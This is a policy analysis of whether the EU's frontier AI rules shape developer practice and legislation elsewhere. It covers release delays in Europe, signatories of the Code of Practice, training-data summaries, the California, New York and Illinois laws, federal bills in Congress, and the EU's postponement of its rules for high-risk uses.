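A developer trains a frontier model once and then runs identical copies in data centres around the world. Suppose it spends €3 million on tests that the EU requires. Selling the same model in Texas adds nothing to that cost, so the extension cost, c, is close to zero. To sell Americans a model that had not been through the tests, the company would have to train a separate one, which would cost far more than the tests.

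Security for model weights is even harder to confine to Europe. A company that secured only its European servers would not protect the weights, because a thief could steal the same file from a server in Virginia. Canadian flax exporters similarly depended on their least careful supplier.

The Code of Practice also requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it works. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the safety framework must describe their roles. A company could appoint a separate risk team for Europe, but that team would study the same model as the company's other risk team.

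Release dates are easier to vary by region. A company that wanted to launch quickly could release its model in the United States while outside testers took the 20 or more working days that the Code recommends. Blocking European users in the meantime would require little more than a check on their location. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the company about a month of sales outside Europe.

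Developers can also vary by region the filters that block dangerous requests to a model, much as Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions only in Europe. They have little reason to do this for weapons and cyberattacks, because attackers anywhere can harm Europeans and can easily disguise their location. Filters against political manipulation are more likely to differ, because the American state laws do not cover that risk and some American users would resent the filters.

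Rules on training data are the hardest to satisfy cheaply. The differentiation cost, D, is high because a European version would have to be trained separately. The extension cost may also be high, because excluding certain personal data or copyrighted works from a single worldwide model may make it worse. A company facing both costs has good reason to fight the rule or hold the product back.

### How often does Europe get models late?

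*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11 percent of the releases reached the EU later than the US or never reached it, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

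The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for 68 delays and non-releases, a total that appears to combine the EU and UK cases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

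This fits the formula well. Data protection law affects what goes into a model, where changes are expensive, while the AI Act's safety duties mostly apply to a model the company has already decided to build.

The British figures also show that a law's burden depends on more than its text. Britain kept most of the GDPR, yet its users waited less often than EU users. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. If so, some of the burden of serving Europe came from uncertainty, which regulators can reduce without loosening the rules.

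GovAI checked each release against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability, and found that the UK never had to wait for the top model and the EU waited only once, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in its web app there 71 days after the American launch. European developers could build applications on the same model from the first day, so Anthropic delayed one form of access but did not make a separate version for Europe.

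Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They limited several powerful models to selected organisations, however, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU itself had to wait for access. GovAI suggests that delays to public releases became rarer because the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell widely, or because regulators had made the rules clearer.

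The study infers the causes of delays from public sources, and a company that publicly blames regulation may be trying to weaken the rule as well as explain a delay. The data also cover only the first ten months of the AI Act's model duties, before the Commission could enforce them. The absence of delays under the AI Act is good evidence that preparing for the duties did not keep models out of Europe, but it does not show what companies will do when they face fines.

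In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to count delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but a short delay harms users much less than a permanent absence, and the 11 percent figure combines the two.

### Licences and features that leave Europe out

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a version of its Llama model that could handle images and sound, but not in the EU. The problem was complying with the GDPR, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* points out that other versions of Llama were free for companies to download and build on, so the decision denied European firms a model that their foreign competitors could use. When Meta released the first of these models that September,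 its licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models.

Meta gave Llama away, which also helps to explain why it held back more releases than its competitors. It lost little direct revenue by leaving Europeans out, so P, the profit from the strict market in the formula, was small, and even a moderate legal risk could outweigh it.

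A similar calculation applies to single features. Google's Gemini Spark is an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as starting a flight booking with the user's browser and saved passwords. It reached more than 160 countries in July 2026, but not the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google gave no reason and that Europeans pay the same prices for subscriptions without Spark. Google loses little by withholding it as long as they keep subscribing.

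The AI Act probably does not explain Spark's absence, because it does not cover services that Google offers only in Britain or Switzerland. Data protection is a more likely cause, because both countries have privacy laws close to the GDPR. Google may also have found it convenient to treat the whole region as one market.

Apple said its rebuilt Siri assistant would not launch in the EU with its 2026 iPhone software. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and the Commission's demand that rival assistants get the same access to the phone as Siri. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026 and brought it to the EU on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). Users there choose separately what Muse can read in their accounts and whether their conversations can help improve Meta's models (GeekRadar, *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access*, 2026).

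The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed earlier delays for which Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI the AI Act and Meta the GDPR. The AI Act had only just entered into force in 2024 and its main duties did not yet apply, so OpenAI's delay shows caution about a new law more than the cost of complying with it.

These examples all depend on companies being able to identify Europeans by location. Nationality is harder to check. When a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, according to the AFP report *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026).

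### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Developers made their clearest public choice about the EU's safety rules when they decided whether to sign the Code. On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, three of China's leading developers.

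Signing the Code of Practice mainly makes compliance in Europe easier. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on checking whether they follow the Code. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also expected smaller fines for signatories, and reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. None of this requires signatories to do anything for customers outside Europe.

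xAI's partial signature matches the difference between rules on finished models and rules on training data. The company accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter asks for work on a finished model that xAI can use in every market, while a copyright policy may restrict what the company can train on in the first place.

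Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported, and argued that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed in September 2026. In July 2026, however, it signed a separate voluntary EU code on marking AI-generated content, which requires signatories to add invisible watermarks to images and video, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. About 190 organisations signed that code, as CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reported.

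In September 2026 Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Since Meta has accepted other safety promises, its objection seems to be to this particular Code or to the regulator behind it.

Meta could not avoid the Act's safety duties by releasing its models openly. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that publishing the weights of Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, could spare the company some of the documentation it owes the AI Office. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Muse Wonder is such a model, Meta has the full safety duties whether or not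 it publishes the weights.

### What do developers publish for Europe and for everyone else?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how a company can meet two laws with one document. It serves as the safety framework that Californian law requires and, in the EU, as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. OpenAI assigns the European duties to its Irish subsidiary and the Californian ones to an American company, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. The framework covers four kinds of harm: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Californian law does not require developers to study manipulation, so OpenAI has included a European requirement in a document it publishes for everyone.

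This is a small example of a de facto effect, but Europe had less influence on the rest of the framework. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, as the foundation of its approach and says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also published a safety policy in 2023. In July 2025, when the Commission released the Code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched the Code's safety measures with practices that developers had already adopted. A company that follows such measures worldwide may be continuing what it did before.

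Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers following the Code still choose what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose that these were choices. Two developers could therefore follow the Code in every country and still hold their models to very different standards.

Developers have a real choice between one version and several when they write model reports for the AI Office. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team deciding whether to write a report for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also use. If the AI Office asks for a standard summary of which model the company tested, how, and with what access, officials in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and avoid repeating the tests. If it accepts reports in any form, Christoph expects each government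 to design its own template, and the team may end up preparing five packages. In the formula, a shared template lowers c for the next country. Christoph wants the EU to adopt one, so the argument is as much a recommendation as a forecast.

Training-data summaries look more like paperwork for Europe. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish one. In August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported that it had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It left out models that have until 2027 to comply.

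The researchers graded 38 of the summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template calls for a list of the web domains a developer has crawled, but no company provided one. Google published one summary for a family of models trained in different ways, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote one for each model. Several summaries were hard to find, and OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the researchers found a summary.

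The researchers' count of missing summaries depends partly on how they read the law. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the law may not require a second one if OpenAI built Sol from Luna without changing it much. The researchers will treat such models as separate in future assessments because both are large and advanced. Even without the disputed cases, the low grades show that many developers did the minimum. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the AI Office's first requests for information singled out companies that had published no summary.

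American authors can read the summaries as easily as European authors can, just as Americans can search much of the chemical data that companies registered under REACH. A company cannot confine the information to Europe, but it can make the summary vague and hard to find, which similarly limits what Americans learn from it.

### Why citing the AI Act is not complying with it

The figure most often quoted for the Act's influence abroad comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Of the companies that cite the Act, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based".

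The percentage describes a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those, about 205 companies, refer to the Act. About 96 of the 205, or roughly 3 percent of the sample, are based outside the EU, and 35 percent of those 96, about 34 firms, are American.

Many of these companies may also have to follow the Act. Hajdari first writes that non-EU firms citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that it covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. As with the GDPR, a de facto effect would require companies to extend the protections to customers outside the EU, and the figure does not measure whether they do.

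Citing the Act also does not show that a company has changed anything. The foundation collected public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and did not audit the companies. Firms that cite the Act are more likely to report a strategy and board oversight. But even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72 percent of all the companies conduct no AI impact assessments. Most of the firms also use AI without building frontier models, so the data provide little evidence about frontier developers.

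The evidence on companies in general has led to opposite conclusions. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that large companies will follow the strictest law everywhere because separate governance systems for each market would be too complex, risky and inefficient. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent than when the EU regulated online shops and social media. The opinion article's argument is plausible for a safety framework but too broad for AI products generally, as companies' separate privacy policies in 2018 showed.

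### A judgement for each duty

The table applies the cost comparison to the main duties. The judgements concern models that companies sell in both Europe and the United States.

| Duty | Cost of extending it (c) | Cost of confining it to Europe (D) | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | Almost none after the first tests | Very high, as it needs a second model | Likely worldwide |
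| Protecting the weights | Low, as every copy is the same | Very high, as one weak site exposes them all | Likely worldwide |
| Safety framework and risk staff | Low | Moderate, as two teams would study one model | Likely worldwide |
| Filters against weapons and cyberattacks | Some lost customers | Low, but harm crosses borders | Likely worldwide |
| Filters against manipulation | Possibly high in the United States | Low | Unclear |
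| Waiting for outside testers | Up to a month or more of sales | Low | Unclear |
| Limits on training data | High | High | Unclear; companies may delay or resist |
| Reporting incidents | Legal and commercial exposure | Low | Likely split |
| Model reports for the AI Office | Risk of revealing secrets | Low | Likely split |
| Training-data summaries | Risk of lawsuits | Low | Likely split, though anyone can read them |
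| Protecting whistleblowers | Moderate | Low, as employment law is already local | Likely split |

A developer will probably have one team monitor its model for incidents worldwide, because it cannot know in advance where something will go wrong. Its reports to each government can still differ. For example, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically where their incidents had affected the EU.

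The judgement on waiting for outside testers is the most likely to change. GovAI's figures for early 2026 suggest that companies preferred to launch everywhere at once, but the figures cover a period when nobody could fine a developer for launching in Europe too soon. A developer that now fears a penalty could finish testing before releasing anywhere, so that Americans also benefit from the European rule, or it could launch in the United States first and in Europe later.

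## Are American and other legislatures copying Europe's frontier AI rules?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois resemble Europe's rules for frontier models, probably because both drew on the same older sources rather than because American legislators copied Europe. Companies had written safety frameworks, and an American president had set a threshold for frontier models, before the EU finished its rules or any state passed a law. Congress is now building on the state laws, and few governments elsewhere have copied the AI Act.

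### Imitation or common descent?

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Both tied a model's safeguards to tests of what the model could do. In May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a Seoul summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories, 20 by CSIS's count, promised to publish frameworks and to withhold any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

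The computing threshold came from the US federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS says that figure became a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were working on the AI Act's requirements for models at about the same time, although they chose a threshold ten times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most of the state bills still use its threshold.

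| Year | Companies and summits | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety policies | Negotiators agree duties for general-purpose models in December | Biden signs his order in October |
| 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments in May | AI Act becomes law in June; first draft of the Code appears in November | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 in September |
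| 2025 | Anthropic proposes a transparency law | Commission publishes the final Code in July | California adopts SB 53 in September; New York's legislature passes RAISE in June and its governor signs it in December |
| 2026 | | Commission can enforce the model duties from August | Illinois adopts SB 315 |

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required safety protocols, outside audits and incident reports, before the first draft of the Code was published. New York's legislature passed RAISE a month before the final Code. But legislators in both states could have read the drafts, so the dates alone do not rule out borrowing.

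The wording of the state laws mostly points to American sources. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports that California's SB 53 measures training in "integer or floating-point operations". Biden's executive order uses the same phrase, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. California regulates "catastrophic risk" and the EU "systemic risk". The closest match to the EU's rules is California's 15-day deadline for reporting some incidents, but its legislators could easily have chosen that number independently. New York's 72 hours is a common deadline for reporting data breaches, including under the GDPR.

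Several of the same people worked on both sets of rules. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and began his work on the Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that led to SB 53. According to CSIS, many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, took part in both processes, as did Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Ideas could have travelled in either direction, so this overlap is evidence against a one-way export of European rules, but it does not rule out some European influence.

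California's politicians credited local sources for SB 53. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a "blueprint" for policy beyond the state, especially without federal rules. The law's opening findings describe published frameworks as a best practice that major developers had already adopted. Such statements are weak evidence against European influence, because American politicians gain little by admitting that they followed a European model.

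Legal recognition is a better test of copying. If California saw its law as a version of Europe's, it could accept reports that companies had already filed in Brussels. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that state officials may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. That power does not cover foreign rules. CSIS compared six state bills with the Code and describes none that accepts a European filing. OpenAI's single framework for both places must therefore satisfy each law separately.

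In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with California's requirements, but the final law did not go that far. OpenAI was trying to avoid a second set of duties, whereas the exporters Bradford describes lobby for their domestic rivals to bear the same costs they do.

CSIS also concludes that the rules "coevolved" and that the Brussels effect does not explain their similarity. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the report, advises a political group in the European Parliament and has no obvious reason to play down Europe's influence. But the report was written to persuade Washington to build on the state laws, and that would be harder if readers thought of those laws as European.

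### From SB 1047 to Illinois

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was much stricter than the laws that followed. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a committee of the California Assembly, the bill also would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

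In his veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them so that others can check them.

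SB 53 adopted most of those recommendations, but like SB 1047 it leaves out smaller models, which was Newsom's objection. Industry opposition explains the change better than the veto message does. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over that bill.

| Provision | Where it appeared | What happened to it |
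|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | No later state law includes it |
| Duties for computing clusters | SB 1047 | No later state law includes them |
| Ban on releasing models that are too dangerous | SB 1047 and an early version of RAISE | New York removed it, and no state requires it |
| Compulsory outside audits or evaluations | SB 1047 and earlier versions of SB 53 and RAISE | California and New York removed them; Illinois requires audits |
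| Coverage of cheap models distilled from larger ones | An early version of RAISE, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model | New York removed it |

The laws that survived require less than the companies promised in Seoul, since none makes a developer withhold a dangerous model. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, no state or federal authority could have compelled it to. The shutdown duty has returned in Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

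The states did copy one another. New York dropped its test of training costs and adopted California's revenue test, and it lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, as California had done. A pending Massachusetts bill uses the same figures. CSIS suggests California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" once it became the least controversial version available. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise say it inspired the New York and Illinois laws. No state has changed its thresholds or definitions to match Europe's.

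### Washington tries to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, then dropped it. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and replace them with a light federal framework.

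Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It paired federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could reach all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

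The draft's federal duties came largely from the states. Its definitions followed the states' with a few changes, such as no longer requiring a catastrophe to result from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also used independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' work, which Virginia and Connecticut had recently written into law.

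Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The bill's sponsors called it a "risk-based" framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The EU uses the same phrase for the AI Act, but critics of REACH had used it against Europe two decades earlier, so it is weak evidence of where the bill came from.

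By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### The three bills of late 2026

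After Democrats won control of Congress in November, the main proposals became stricter and would no longer override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
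|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government safety standards |
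| Other powers and duties | Least prescriptive of the three | Licensing system for advanced models | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others |

None of these copies the European rules. The AI Act requires no licence, so the MONITOR Act would make the United States stricter than Europe when a model is released. The SAFE AI Act would apply its tests before a company uses a model internally, a stage that may fall under the European research exemption. It would also let officials require human oversight of AI research, which could in effect ban fully automating it.

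Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. That bill probably has the best prospects, because it is closest to a text that several Republicans sponsored in July. Those Republicans may ask for the override provision to be restored in return for their votes.

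Such a trade would resemble the 2016 chemicals reform, in which companies accepted a stronger regulator and Congress limited what states could do. The bills of December 2026 would give companies the regulator without limiting the states. A bargain like this can fail, as it did on privacy, where the main disputes were over state law and the right to sue. The SAFE AI Act raises both issues again by leaving stronger state laws in place and making developers liable. Schiff represents California, whose Democrats have defended its laws before, as Barbara Boxer did on chemicals and Nancy Pelosi did on privacy.

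Frontier developers may also feel less pressure to bargain than chemical makers, who faced separate bans in many states. The developers face three similar laws based on their own practices, although Illinois's audits make those laws less alike. The White House may soon reduce that difference without a new law, because it has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

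### What other countries have done

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, found few copies of the AI Act abroad. Most of Bologa's evidence concerns the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than its duties for frontier models.

- **South Korea** passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review, but they need no outside audit, and fines stop at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The government set the computing threshold for the law's separate safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order.
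- **Brazil** has come closer to the European model. Its Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that sorted AI systems by risk, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. The bill then went to the lower house.
- **Canada** began work on a law similar to the AI Act in 2022. CEPA still counted it as a possible follower, but the bill had lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.
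- **The United Kingdom** has avoided a single AI law and relies on guidance for each sector.

Norway is adopting the AI Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it has agreed by treaty to take on much EU law. Peru has passed two AI laws that echo the EU's, though analysts doubt it can enforce them.

South Korea is the most informative case because it had moved closer to Europe on both chemicals and privacy. The AI Act offers foreign governments no reward comparable to an adequacy decision. South Korea also wants its own AI companies to succeed, and it paired the new law with tax breaks and research money. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* reports that other governments also want domestic AI companies and models trained in their own languages. As in the older cases, governments with producers to protect have less reason to copy Europe.

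CEPA gives further reasons why other legislatures have not copied the Act. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way even European lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also legislated before international talks had settled on an approach, and its rules impose high costs before a product goes on sale.

The strongest counterargument is that the law is still young, and Europe's privacy rules took decades to spread. CEPA itself suggests that a single well-publicised disaster could lead politicians to adopt the European text. The hacking incidents of 2026 partly tested this, and members of Congress turned to American regulatory models. Countries with fewer legislative staff and no template of their own might respond differently.

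### Would a copy spread weaker protection?

Almada and Radu (*The Brussels Side-Effect*, 2024) expected the AI Act to spread and thought this could do harm. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. That law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works better for a faulty hair dryer than for discrimination, because some rights violations are hard to measure and many small ones can add up to a serious harm. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so developers and private standards bodies are left to decide what they mean in practice.

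Countries that copied the Act would have the same weaknesses. Almada and Radu add that the EU was pushing the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, to write its AI treaty along the same lines. That could close off another way of protecting rights.

The argument is weaker for frontier rules because they mainly address deaths, injuries and property damage, which product safety law was designed for. However, nobody can calculate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. The American state laws also leave out manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a country that copied California would protect rights less than one that copied Europe. The point about developers interpreting their own duties is stronger, since signatories of the Code still decide much of what counts as safe.

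### Are governments learning from one another?

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, and rejects the view that others either adopt or refuse a European standard. In this theory, governments face a problem that none of them knows how to solve, so each tries its own method, watches the others and borrows selectively. On this view, the EU should learn from other countries as much as they learn from it.

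Crum gives several reasons to expect this for AI. The technology's risks are unusually uncertain, and companies may want regulation because it gives customers grounds to trust them. The AI Act leaves many of its standards to later codes and technical bodies, so other countries would find it hard to copy in full. Developers can also adapt AI products to each market, which weakens the influence of European rules on companies.

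The development of the frontier rules supports Crum on several points. EU negotiators used an American threshold as a benchmark, and the same experts advised Brussels and California. But his argument about adapting products covers applications such as hiring tools, whereas developers sell the same frontier model in many countries. He also expected the AI market to be less concentrated than social media, but CSIS finds that only a handful of firms can afford to keep developing frontier models.

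Legislators also need results to learn from, and California's law and the Commission's enforcement both began only in 2026. So far, legislators have borrowed drafts, advisers and political compromises, with little evidence of which rules make models safer. Ziosi and colleagues hope that the disclosures SB 53 requires from companies will supply some of that evidence. Comparing Illinois's compulsory audits with California's optional ones could supply more.

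## Will governments compete to weaken frontier AI rules?

So far, governments have postponed some rules on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, but have mostly left the safety duties for frontier models in place. Critics use "race to the bottom" for several kinds of weakening:

- A government loosens its rules to attract AI companies or to keep them.
- A government loosens its rules because a trading partner threatens tariffs or other penalties.
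- A developer cuts its own safety work to release a model before its rivals do.

Developers may race each other by cutting corners, but a regulatory race is a competition between governments. We would expect a government competing for companies to loosen its rules unprompted, mainly where companies could otherwise move away. We would expect a government giving in to a threat to loosen the rules its trading partner complained about.

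### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The AI omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

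The omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, including the four for models with systemic risk, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule in August 2026. It also widened the AI Office's authority to cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The omnibus therefore slightly strengthened the regulator's power over frontier developers.

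In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause on both the model duties and the high-risk duties. The Commission refused, and in November it proposed to delay only the high-risk duties.

The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report blamed complex digital rules for part of Europe's weakness in technology, had called for a pause in the high-risk duties. The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet those duties were also late, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice. The late standards explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties but not the duties for general-purpose models, and concern about competitiveness helps to explain why it did not enforce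 the high-risk duties without the standards.

The delay only loosely resembles a race to the bottom. The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving from Paris to Texas, and loosening it would not attract developers to Europe. The delay mostly helps European banks, manufacturers and software firms that build or use high-risk systems. The frontier duties fall mainly on American companies, so the EU has less to gain by relaxing them. As with GM crops, Europe has been strictest where strict rules cost its own producers least. This pattern gives American officials some grounds to complain that the EU is easier on its own firms.

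Governments have more reason to compete over rules on training data. Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so a developer can train a model in a country with loose rules and sell it elsewhere. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train on published works unless the owners objected, partly to attract AI companies. It backed away after protests from musicians and writers.

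Britain also provides the best evidence of a government holding back on frontier safety. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Race theories would predict both reasons. As of December 2026 Britain still has no such law.

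### American threats over EU digital rules

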